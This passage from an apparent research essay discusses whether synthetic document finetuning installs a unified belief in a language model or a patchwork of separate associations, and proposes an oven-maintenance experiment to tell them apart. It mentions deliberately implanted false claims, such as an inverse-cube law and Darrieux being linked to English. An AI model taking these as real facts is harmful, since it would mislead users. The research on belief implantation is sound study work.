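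The patchwork view explains SDF's success differently. Forty thousand varied documents might install thousands of separate associations, such as one for recipes, one for ovens and one for the cost of equipment, which together cover most of the questions a researcher would think to ask. This would explain why more varied documents lead to wider use of the fact, why documents resembling the task work best, and why a model can use the inverse-cube law in one setting and reject it in another.

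Some results, however, suggest that different questions share at least part of one representation. English documents changed answers in Korean, and training on varied ways of recalling a fact helped models draw conclusions that the training hadn't included. The experiments with the tag don't clearly add to this evidence. The model used claims on which it had never seen a document, but the prompt contained those claims, and models are generally much better at using facts given there than facts stored in their weights.

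Ordinary training also consists of many documents. If many articles about Darrieux taught the model separate associations between her and French, SDF could match that knowledge perfectly by installing separate associations with English. Belief depth compares an implanted fact with the model's other knowledge, so a high score shows that the two are alike but not whether either is a fact-level belief.

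Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing everything about the wear, lifetime and cost of ovens from the documents before training on them. They would first check that the unedited model predicts that hotter ovens wear out sooner. If the trained model still raised its estimate of the maintenance budget, it would have combined the new temperature with something it had learned before the edit. If the estimate changed only when the documents discussed maintenance, the associations would be enough to explain the change.
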